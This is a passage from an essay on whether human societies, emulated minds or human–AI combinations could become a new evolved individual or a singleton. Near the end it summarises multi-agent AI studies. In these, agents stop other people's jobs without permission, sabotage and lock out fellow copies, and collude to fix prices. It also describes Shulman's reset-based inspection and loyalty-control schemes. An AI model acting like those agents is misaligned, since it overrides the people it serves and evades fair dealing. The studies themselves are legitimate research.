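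However, independent reproduction doesn't always prevent a transition. Mitochondria still reproduce, but their success depends on their host's. People whose country collapses can often emigrate and raise children elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on people being able to leave one society and reproduce in another. A world society would remove that option, although its members would still compete with each other.

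### Four controls and their weaknesses

Because the competition continues, societies have to restrain it. Heylighen and Campbell describe four ways in which they do so.

The simplest way to enforce rules is mutual monitoring, in which people watch each other and criticise, shun or punish those who break them. This works well in groups small enough for everyone to meet, but much less well among strangers. It can also protect a small group at the expense of the larger one around it. Factory workers usually know which colleagues do careless work, but they tend to cover for them and feel that this is right. Scientists discover most cases of fraud by watching their colleagues in the laboratory, and those who report it often become outcasts.

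Internalised restraint works even when nobody is watching, because people believe that breaking the rules is wrong or that a god will punish it. Heylighen and Campbell note that the early states with a full division of labour were all theocracies, which spent heavily on temples and royal tombs. They suggest that the tombs made the afterlife more believable, since the rulers were evidently willing to pay for it. But a large population develops rival beliefs. A moral rule loses authority when the neighbours follow a different one, and some rules apply only to fellow believers.

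Law can work among people who do not share a religion, but no state could afford to rely on law alone, because it would need a police officer beside every citizen. Legislators also cannot foresee every situation, so people pay lawyers to find loopholes, legislators close them with more detailed rules, and the law becomes harder to manage. The people who run the system also have their own interests. High Soviet officials, for example, had special shops and easier university admission for their children. Ordinary workers knew this and became cynical about the official ideal of equality.

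An experiment from around 1950 helps explain why groups put up with such leaders. Each member of a five-person group received a few playing cards, and the group had to find the best poker hand in their combined cards. Groups whose messages all passed through one central person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. Groups whose members could all talk to each other came second, and with practice they gradually began to use a central person too. Heylighen and Campbell infer that a coordinator can be worth having even if he takes a great deal for himself, although they don't claim that the card task is typical. A singleton's central agency could likewise be both useful and exploitative.

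Markets, the fourth control, work without central direction. A seller who asks too much loses customers, so each person's self-interest limits everyone else's. But sellers can take the money and deliver nothing, and buyers can pay with forged notes, so markets depend on the other three controls. Prices can also run out of control, as when investors who expect a rise cause one by buying.

The four controls can also conflict. A person's religion may require one thing, the law another, the market a third and friends a fourth, and no higher authority reconciles them. Heylighen and Campbell give examples of these failures but don't measure how common they are. States with hundreds of millions of citizens manage with the same four controls, so the weaknesses don't prevent large societies from existing. They do suggest that such societies are much more loosely organised than an animal's body.

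### Drifting beliefs and outside enemies

Shared beliefs could make all four controls more consistent. People tend to adopt whatever most of those around them believe, which the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson call conformist transmission. This soon makes everyone's beliefs similar in a small group, but in a large society it makes people similar to their neighbours while beliefs in different places diverge. Heylighen and Campbell call this divergence "memetic drift", after Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea or habit that spreads by copying. Beliefs can also become distorted as people pass them on, like a message whispered round a circle, and even an accurate copy can take on a new meaning in new circumstances.

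Copying errors are only part of what keeps cooperative beliefs from spreading around the world. Heylighen and Campbell hoped that computer networks might spread these beliefs because they copy messages with almost no errors, but Christians remained divided into separate churches even after printing made their New Testaments nearly identical. Heylighen and Campbell also observe that people prefer to communicate with those who already share their beliefs, and a faster network doesn't change that preference.

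Shared beliefs also tend to make people loyal to their own group and cold or hostile towards others, which Heylighen and Campbell call "clique selfishness". It occurs in families and offices as well as nations, so the same two people may be allies in one dispute and opponents in another. An outside threat strengthens the loyalty. Campbell and the anthropologist Robert LeVine surveyed theories of conflict between groups and found that scholars had endorsed this principle most often. Insecure leaders can exploit this effect by exaggerating foreign threats.

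A world government would have no foreigners to unite against, which is a serious difficulty. Heylighen and Campbell doubt Turchin's prediction that nations will inevitably form one, partly for this reason and partly because there is no competition between worlds to favour the better organised ones. They still want a world government and call designing one "our highest priority". They suggest that it could attract support by offering a way to put injustices right without war.

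### Persistence, growth and reproduction

Suppose people overcame all these obstacles and formed a stable, united world society. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) argues that even large, cohesive societies do not fit the theory of transitions in individuality, which explains new individuals as the result of natural selection among groups. Selection builds complex adaptations only in a Darwinian population, whose members reproduce and pass on their differences. Societies rarely reproduce as units, so the theory cannot explain their unity. Nejad Kourki adds that people have not left reproduction to a special class, as body cells and worker ants have.

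Someone could object that things can succeed without reproducing. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) applies the biologist Leigh Van Valen's three modes of selection to societies.

| Mode of selection | What counts as success | Example in nature | Example among societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasting longer | A single-celled organism survives hard times inside a cyst | A state outlives its neighbours |
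| Growth | Becoming larger | A clone of aspen trees spreads across a hillside | An empire absorbs its neighbours |
| Reproduction | Leaving more surviving offspring | Faster rabbits leave more young | A society splits into several new ones |

Selection acts on living things in all three modes at once, but McShea argues that only reproduction builds adaptations as complex as a circulatory system, because each offspring is a separate trial. Suppose one change in a hundred is an improvement. A parent with a hundred offspring, each with a different change, can expect one to be improved, and that one can become the parent of the next hundred. Something that never reproduces and makes one change at a time needs a hundred attempts on average, and it has to survive all the failures.

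McShea thinks most human societies leave no offspring, although they do sometimes split, and he regards the colonies of the Western powers as offspring of a kind. He thinks the societies that succeed usually do so by spreading. For example, the historian Peter Turchin attributes the growth of states largely to war and new weapons such as chariots and firearms. But when a state conquers ten neighbours, one large state replaces eleven, which leaves fewer separate states for selection to act on.

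A society can also try several changes at once, since one province may reform its schools while another reforms its taxes. Waring and Wood note that people can innovate deliberately, whereas genetic mutations are largely random. These two abilities may well explain how societies develop complex institutions without having offspring. But if so, selection among whole societies does not produce those institutions, which is Nejad Kourki's point. Nejad Kourki would look for other explanations, such as models of how people's interests come to align.

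McShea is more cautious than Nejad Kourki, who considers it a conceptual mistake to apply the theory to human history. McShea calls his own judgements "impressionistic", because nobody has compared how often societies and organisms reproduce, grow or persist. He does not discuss whether a transition might be under way but incomplete, so his argument is compatible with Stearns's. He also allows that societies may have become individuals by some other route, but asks whether biologists should then use the same name for it.

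### Groups without clear boundaries

McShea also objects that selection needs a distinct thing to act on. He calls something an entity to the extent that its parts are better connected with each other than with anything outside. The chocolates in a box are separate entities until they melt and run together. Human groups overlap, because one person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a profession, each with different members. Families extend across villages, and trade associations across national borders. In an animal, each cell lies inside one organ and each organ inside one body. An army's chain of command is not this kind of nesting, because a sergeant is not a part of a captain. McShea notes that Stearns made a related suggestion, that the human transition may have stalled as "group boundaries became fuzzy".

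If McShea is right, the trade and communication that Heylighen took as evidence of a global superorganism make it less likely that nations are becoming individuals. Humanity as a whole fits McShea's definition of an entity better than any nation does, because hardly any of its connections lead outside it. But there is only one humanity, so the lack of reproducing competitors is an even larger problem for it than it is for nations.

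The philosopher Kim Sterelny, as Nejad Kourki reports, has similar doubts about hunter-gatherers. People move so freely between bands of a few dozen that the bands differ too little for selection to favour one over another. Larger groups with a common language and culture differ more, but they don't act as units. Each of these communities also competes with only a few others and may last for many generations, so selection among them would be slow. Because hunter-gatherers adapted fairly quickly to new conditions, Sterelny thinks the replacement of one group by another played only a minor part in that adaptation.

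He also rejects counting births and new arrivals as a group's reproductive success, since a large tree is not fitter just because it has more cells. And customs lack clear lines of descent, because people learn from several others and from their own experience.

Nejad Kourki grants that settled villages had firmer boundaries than bands, although objects and ideas still travelled widely between them. States have even firmer boundaries, with borders, citizenship and armies, so Sterelny's problem of identifying the groups is less serious for them. His objection about the number of competitors still applies.

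### What cultural group selection answers

Defenders of a human transition often reply with cultural group selection, the theory that groups whose customs promote cooperation tend to outlast or displace others. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* grants that people migrate too much for genetic selection among groups to have mattered greatly on its own. But migrants can change their customs, unlike their genes.

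Suppose that the groups in the example with 80 and 20 cooperators consist of people, that 25 from each swap places as before, and that all the newcomers copy the majority around them. The cooperative group then has 85 cooperators and the other has 15. If *r* measures similarity of custom, it rises from 0.36 to 0.49, so the groups differ more than they did before anyone moved. Punishing people who break local rules has a similar effect. This argument answers Stearns's objection about migration without changing what counts as a transition, at least in groups small enough for conformity to keep members' beliefs similar.

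A group that displaces its rivals may simply grow, so displacement doesn't answer Nejad Kourki's objection. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* nevertheless concludes that human evolution was probably a full major transition. It counts a transition as major if groups suppressed differences in reproductive success among their members, so that selection between groups became the main force. West and colleagues also require that the parts can no longer reproduce outside the whole, so the disagreement is partly about the definition. The paper's conclusion is also about the groups our ancestors lived in, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show that nations or humanity are becoming individuals.

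### From genes to culture

Waring and Wood think that studies of a human transition have paid too little attention to how genes and culture interact. They argue that inheritance is moving from genes to culture. Genes seem to have once held culture back, since stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, and archaeologists suspect that early humans could not learn anything more complicated. Cultural change now often drives genetic change. For example, after some peoples began to keep dairy animals, genes that let adults digest milk became an advantage and spread. Because culture works mainly through organised groups, Waring and Wood expect individuality to pass from the person to the cultural group.

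They also point out that culture can spread much faster than genes. A human generation lasts two or three decades, while a person can learn a technique and teach it to someone else within minutes. This may help explain how hunter-gatherers adapted so quickly. But only the passing of knowledge between people is this fast. A society that learns quickly may still take centuries to produce another society, or may never do so. McShea says his objections apply equally whether inheritance is genetic or cultural.

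A new form of inheritance also probably does not have to create a new individual. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, hold that language gave people a new way to transmit information and changed the internal organisation of existing individuals, but did not create a higher-level entity. If they are right, the growing importance of culture would be a major transition in the broad sense, and Waring and Wood would need a further argument to show that cultural groups have become individuals.

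Jablonka made a different argument in 1994, which Carmel follows, that societies need not match the biological pattern because their members can change their behaviour. Jablonka and Lamb's account of heredity supports this. They count communication as inheritance when it reproduces one individual's trait in another, and when differences in the first lead to similar differences in the second.

This idea could be extended to whole societies. If fifty countries copy one country's constitution, a successful institution has spread to all of them without any country having offspring. That would partly answer McShea's complaint that selection among societies is too slow, since fifty countries can also try fifty variations. But only the constitution has left descendants. The countries are still separate, and each may copy its courts from somewhere else. Jablonka's point explains how societies can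 change and removes an objection to cultural evolution in general, but it supports a transition in individuality only if the definition no longer requires the society to reproduce.

### Groups of traditions

Dinah Davison and Richard Michod, whose proposal Nejad Kourki discusses, accept that human groups have no reproductive division of labour. They suggest that the new individuals are instead integrated groups of cultural traditions. To hunt large animals, early humans needed traditions for making tools, killing the animal and preparing the meat, and many of these were useful only together. Davison and Michod compare these traditions to cells with different tasks.

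Nejad Kourki objects that a tradition is more like a trait than an individual, because it is something that people do. Biologists count the joining of genes into chromosomes as a transition, even though a gene can also look like a feature of an organism. But those genes descended from separate molecules that could replicate by themselves, whereas a tradition exists only in what people know and do. Even if Davison and Michod are right, the new individual would be something like a hunting tradition, with the hunters as its carriers, rather than humanity as a single organism.

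In a related proposal, Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán use the word "sociont" for a closed human group together with its culture. Carmel and colleagues report that Andersson and Czárán date its origin to more than half a million years ago. Nejad Kourki finds it unclear whether a sociont is the group or the way of life, and sees no obvious reason to think it reproduces. Bands exchanged people and ideas too easily to be closed groups, and whole language groups were too poorly organised to act as units.

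### Whether the definition is too narrow

A defender of these proposals could accept that they change the definition but argue that the change is worthwhile. A society might then count as an individual if it were cohesive enough, whether or not it left offspring. Nejad Kourki replies that the theory's explanatory power comes from reproduction, which is how a group could accumulate adaptations over generations. Without reproduction, "individual" is only a name for any cohesive society.

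Nejad Kourki also worries that a loose comparison makes people too ready to accept predictions from biology, such as Carmel's prediction that societies will control their members more as they become more complex. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow have argued that greater complexity does not inevitably bring more control. Some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, seem to have been complex without much control from the top.

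Nejad Kourki adds that believing the prediction could help make it come true, because people who think a complex society must limit their freedom may stop resisting when it does. This is a reason to demand good evidence before accepting the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. Nejad Kourki leaves that question to empirical research.

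## The case that AI copies, or humans joined with AI, would form the new individuals

Human societies face several obstacles to becoming a superorganism: nearly everyone can have children, most members of a large society are not close relatives, and countries seldom leave offspring that resemble them. By contrast, one program can run as a million identical copies, and a parent could pass an AI system on to a child. Some writers therefore expect the next transition in individuality to involve AI copies or humans combined with AI. Carl Shulman, while a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that copies of one mind would form groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. That would be a fraternal transition, like the one from cells to animals. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could combine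 as two unlike microbes did to form the complex cell, which would be an egalitarian transition.

### Workers who accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, begins with emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Nobody has made one, but a 2008 technical roadmap suggested that it might be feasible by mid-century. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to the social insects.

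The argument begins with productivity, which varies widely over a person's day. Suppose that an emulated translator works twice as fast in her first hour after a good night's sleep as she does on average. Her employer saves a copy of her mind at the start of that hour. For each hour of work that comes in, the employer starts a new copy from the file, collects the translation and deletes the copy, so she always works at her fastest rate and never sleeps. For a longer job, one copy first reads the background material, and the employer then saves that copy and starts the others from it. Shulman thinks this method could multiply output severalfold on short tasks.

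An emulation due to be deleted after an hour would try to escape if she cared mainly about herself, but if she were a member of a superorganism, she would accept deletion because other copies would carry on with what she cared about.

A group like this could also improve its members by experiment. It could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned most as the template for the next round, and delete the others. It could do the same with software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though most of these changes would leave a copy confused or ill. Shulman expects more from these experiments than from the best-hour method, because the improvements accumulate. Some improvements would work only on the mind being copied, so rival groups could not use them.

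Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them take part. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's psychology, rather than personal identity. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman notes, this question does not cover copies that exist side by side, as emulations would. But people could also accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death. An employer would need very few such people, since copies of one person could fill every post.

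### Restoring the saved state

Copies of one mind start with the same loyalties but may not keep them. If one copy spends a year guarding a prison and another spends it teaching children, they may develop different goals. Shulman proposes preventing this by replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short time. The group saves one version, tests its loyalty in staged situations and by inspecting the software, and then uses only copies of that version. The saved version stays the same as long as error correction repairs any damage.

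The saved file corresponds to the single egg an animal grows from, and the working copies correspond to its body cells. As in an animal, selection within the group would have few differences to act on.

The drawback is that the copies forget whatever they learn. To keep a lesson, the group has to save a copy that has learned it, and that copy's values may have changed as well.

### Why competition would favour such groups

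As long as an emulation can earn more than it costs to rent a computer, somebody will profit by making another copy. The extra copies push wages down and rents up until wages barely cover the rent. At that point, small differences in productivity determine which emulations survive. Suppose a computer costs $10 an hour and an ordinary emulation produces $10 worth of work on it in that time. A superorganism whose copies produce $12 worth can offer $11 for the same computer, which ordinary emulations cannot afford. Shulman concludes that in an unregulated market, superorganisms would come to make up most of the population.

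Shared values would also help a superorganism recover what it spends on experiments. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, its wages would fall to subsistence, leaving nothing to pay for the research. Patents might prevent this, but Shulman expects piracy to be tempting because emulation labour would be a large part of every business's costs. A group with stable shared values could limit its own numbers, because its members would not defect, in the biologists' sense, by reproducing too much.

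A country could ban this way of working, but Shulman doubts the ban would last. He thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that permitted superorganisms could soon dominate the others.

Shulman also gives a military example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own lives, the 90 per cent chance of dying gives each of them a strong reason not to strike. If they form a superorganism, they regard the loss as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day, because the survivors can use the spoils of war to build new computers and replace the lost copies.

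The example assumes that the saved files and enough industry survive the retaliation. A superorganism might also have values that forbid mass killing. But Shulman does show that the fear of heavy losses, which restrains human states, might not restrain a superorganism. He expects competition within and between countries to make superorganisms predominant unless some form of global governance, such as a singleton, controls the evolutionary pressures.

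### From several superorganisms to a singleton

Shulman thinks superorganisms would also make a singleton easier to create. Inside one country, a government could produce loyal officials to watch every resident and replace each one with a fresh copy before its loyalty changed. He points out that this could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

An inspector who can find another country's hidden weapons can also report its military secrets. To prevent this, Shulman proposes that each country's superorganism contribute copies to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering and whose code anyone can read. All members see the same information, and each has its own way to alert the world to a violation. Other messages have to be short and public, so that nobody can hide secrets in them. At regular intervals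 the whole team returns to its saved state and forgets what it has seen.

A country could therefore admit the inspectors without giving away its secrets, unless it broke the treaty. Shulman argues that such arrangements, with more members and wider powers, could unite many superorganisms in a global singleton. The superorganisms would have a strong reason to agree, because competition would otherwise force them to make risky changes to their own minds, including some that raised both output and the chance of insanity.

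Such a coalition would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton if it could both detect violations and enforce its rules. However, it would be a treaty among lineages that still had different values, so it would be less united than any of its members. The competition before the treaty might also have produced minds with inhuman values. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations very carefully.

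### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman draws on, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that shared values make coordination easier, but doubts that they help enough to justify the resources needed to maintain them in a large group. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a team or firm share them more closely than the members of a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may also drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of resources. He adds that a group with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly.

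He objects that short-lived copies would slow innovation. Suppose one copy of a mind becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent lawyer. There may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both skills. The group then has to use an all-rounder who is worse at each job, or keep a separate file for each profession and check each one for changes in values. Animals don't face this choice because their liver and nerve cells do different work with the same genes, whereas training an emulation changes the same mind that holds its loyalties.

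Hanson also suspects that greater loyalty would weaken other traits, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already shaped people for loyal teamwork. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other people, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

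The argument from contracts seems weaker for copies that run for only an hour, because a copy that remembers agreeing can still change its mind before the hour ends, and someone must then enforce the agreement. Hanson's argument about size is stronger. He expects all the workers in one line of work to be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and so to coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason for this to extend to the whole world. Shulman's inspection teams, which Hanson's post does not discuss, could extend control further because they require secure software rather than shared values. Even if superorganisms could not grow very large, several of them might still form a singleton.

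### How well copies with one goal work together

Nobody can yet test these arguments on emulations, but AI agents provide a rough test because any number can run on the same language model. These agents are programs that use the model to carry out tasks on their own.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team were copies of one model and shared a goal, but each had its own part of the work and its own conversation history. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

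No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. Since a missed case was fatal, the share of cases caught indicates how much weight the agents gave to safety.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models from Anthropic. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a program that recommended news articles and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap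 in that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Therefore, more capable copies were not consistently better or worse at working together.

The teams' main problem in the sepsis task was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agents' programs caught on average 24 points more of the cases than the teams' programs did. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

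No programmer gained anything by leaving a fault alone, so this was not defection. The result supports Hanson's point that agents with the same values can still coordinate badly. An animal's cells also need hormones and nerves to act together, even though they have the same genes.

Neither reviewing each other's work nor using a group chat reliably helped the teams. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document about the safety of the whole system and for one programmer to be responsible for it, with the power to change anyone's work. Teams of copies did best when one member had authority over the whole, so they still needed some central control.

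### Identical code and different goals

In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for several people, with a team in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used five models from three developers. They report each team's results under one model, so the members of a team were apparently copies of that model.

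In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to merge their code before a deadline. The clinic's agents had to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients, and the personal assistants arranged group meals and trips where one person had a special request. The figures below are percentages of the best possible result for the first two settings and success rates for the others.

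| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging code | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |
| Personal assistants | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

In the computing-budget setting, agents using the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall, so overriding a neighbour sometimes helped the group. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

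These gaps reflect differences in information as well as conflict, because the coordinator could see everyone's requests. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had often not yet received the message with the special request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator. Some of the failures therefore came from missing information or poor procedures, which a superorganism could correct.

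An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) isolates the effect of different goals more clearly. Three copies of the same model had four hours to convert one program into another programming language. Each was told to use a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, sabotaged each other's work and tried to lock each other out. Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their own assignments.

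Copies of a program do not automatically share goals. Cloned cells have a common evolutionary interest because they share their genes, but an AI agent's goals come partly from its instructions, which may differ between copies. Even exact copies of a selfish person would have different goals, because each would want to preserve its own life. Shulman avoids this problem by defining a superorganism as a group whose members already share their aims. He also suggests how selfish emulations might become such a group. Someone who cares equally about two future copies of herself will want each to care about the other, and can train them to do so.

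Agents that think alike can sometimes cooperate even when their goals differ. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. Yet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody betrays than if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

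Similar agents also tend to make the same mistakes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between roads in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar loss in groups of nine agents. The loss was smaller when agents in a group received different random numbers rather than the same one.

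This would be a serious weakness in a police force made from one saved mind. A lie that deceived one officer would probably deceive all of them, and officers restored from the saved state could be deceived in the same way. Shulman's joint inspection teams would be less vulnerable because their members come from different lineages.

None of these agents is an emulation, and no competition among groups had favoured models that work well with their own copies. The experiments count against the idea that copies cooperate automatically. They count less against Shulman's argument about competition, which is only that groups of copies that learned to cooperate would displace the rest.

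### Children who inherit an AI

Rainey considers a fraternal transition among humans possible in principle but extremely unlikely. An authority would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children outside their group, and split the successful groups to replace the failed ones. Each group would be genetically mixed, so its offspring groups might not resemble it. People would also do better by breaking the rules, and he thinks the system would collapse without constant, draconian enforcement from outside.

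A partnership with AI seems much easier to him. Humans already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Their devices do not reproduce, but people could copy the contents of one device onto another. A law could require everyone to carry a personal AI that learns from its user, and require parents to copy what their AI has learned onto a new device for each child. Pairs of humans and AIs would then vary, and each new pair would resemble an earlier one. If some pairs raised more children than others, natural selection would act on the pair.

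The law would serve the same purpose as the reeds that keep bacterial mats apart, until the partners depended on each other so much that the law was no longer necessary. The AI needs people from the beginning, and Rainey expects continued selection to make people need the AI too. He suggests that inheriting the AI from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria. He recognises that hammers can also affect people's survival and that their designs improve with use, but a hammer, unlike the AI, does not learn from its owner or respond during use.

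The weak point is the requirement that children keep the AI they inherit. Rainey says that the microbes in the human body would evolve with their hosts as a unit if mothers passed them on and no others arrived later. The same condition applies to AI. If a child can replace an inherited assistant with a better one from a company, assistants can spread without helping anyone raise children. AI today spreads mainly this way, since a company can send the same update to all its users at once.

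Selection on human families would also be slow. Suppose that half of all women raise an average of 2.2 children with one assistant, the other half raise 2.0 with another, and every child receives a copy of its mother's assistant. The more helpful assistant's share would grow from 50 to about 72 per cent in ten generations, or about 250 years, whereas a company could replace both assistants in an afternoon.

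### Partners that a lineage makes for itself

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether the growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to a transition. They mainly compare this possibility to the origin of the complex cell. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the outcome depends on how societies govern AI adoption.

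The comparison is imperfect because the two microbes had separate origins, whereas people make AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) therefore introduces the term "autogenic" for transitions in which a lineage produces the new component itself and then passes it on as part of a larger individual. Most things that lineages produce do not lead to such a transition. Duplicated genes remain parts of the same organism, and tools and language change how people live without making them parts of a new individual.

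But a lineage can produce something that evolves separately. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from one animal to another, and their cells have become Darwinian populations of their own. These cancers still harm their hosts, but in laboratory populations of microbes, mutant cells that exploit a simple group can end up founding new groups, much as eggs found new animals. A component that starts as a cheat can therefore become part of how the whole reproduces.

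Rainey's 2026 paper describes three ways in which AI might take part in a transition, and only two of them produce a new individual.

| Form of AI | Main condition | Whether humans and AI reproduce as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting systems that people retrain and update but that do not reproduce | People's reproductive success depends on their connection to the system | No |
| AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages | Humans and AI form stable partnerships in which both benefit, and something controls their conflicts | Yes, if they become reliably joined |
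| AI systems that children inherit | A stable rule passes on AI shaped by the parents | Yes |

Today's large language models mostly fit the first row. Each new version keeps some of what the previous one acquired, but the models do not reproduce independently. The models could still change which people have the most children. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only together with a particular AI system. Even then, only the humans would reproduce, so the combination would not be a full Darwinian individual.

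Self-copying AI lineages could develop interests that conflict with those of their human partners. Either side might need to punish bad partners or choose better ones, as in some biological symbioses. Rainey thinks inherited AI is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because the rule of inheritance joins the partners from the start.

Businesses might also become individuals in this way, and much sooner than families. Firms vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. Suppose a restaurant company stored its recipes, training methods and management decisions in an AI system. A copy of the system could open a restaurant in another city, recruit staff and run it the same way. If that restaurant then founded others, and successful changes passed from parent to offspring, the market would select among combinations of business and AI. Thore Schönfeldt develops a related proposal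 in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*.

This answers part of the sceptics' objection that human organisations seldom leave offspring, but only if the new businesses become separate units with differences of their own. If headquarters owned every restaurant and updated all their systems each night, the company would be growing rather than reproducing.

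A business of this kind need not have a single mind. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a combination of humans and AI could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive individual.

### A population of rivals

Rainey's proposals lead to many new individuals instead of one. Selection can favour a family with a useful AI only if other families have less useful ones, and a reproducing business only if it competes with others. A MindBlog summary (2025) of Rainey and Hochberg's essay describes a similar future on a larger scale, in which competition between cultures becomes competition between combinations of culture and AI. None of these units would be a singleton, because none could prevent all threats to its supremacy.

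The closest match to a singleton in Rainey's 2026 paper is a single centralised AI that coordinates human affairs. If it were strong enough, it could have the two powers Bostrom requires. But it is a lasting system that does not reproduce, so on Rainey's account it could change the course of human evolution without becoming an evolved individual.

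## Whether something with no rivals can be an evolved individual

Organisms have defences against cheating parts because groups of cells or insects with such defences left more descendants than groups without them. A singleton would have no competitors, so no better-defended rival could replace it. The deepest disagreement about whether a singleton could be the next transition in individuality is over this lack of competition. Those who think it could be cannot solve the problem by supposing that it has rivals, because one of Bostrom's main arguments for a singleton is that it would have none.

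### Why only a singleton could control evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worries that evolution could eliminate the things people value while producing ever more complex and intelligent systems. He imagines a population of emulated human minds. To save money, they hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Minds that insist on doing these things themselves earn less and gradually disappear. The economy might become very productive with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but work without a break, because anyone who takes time off for music, friendship or games falls behind. Bostrom argues that past progress is no assurance against either outcome, but he doesn't predict them.

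Bostrom calls minds that keep these valued activities eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. One way to protect them is to prevent more ruthless competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn, and new combinations of programs can behave in ways nobody foresaw. A society could prevent all such changes only by banning experiments and self-improvement. Bostrom also assumes that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as possible.

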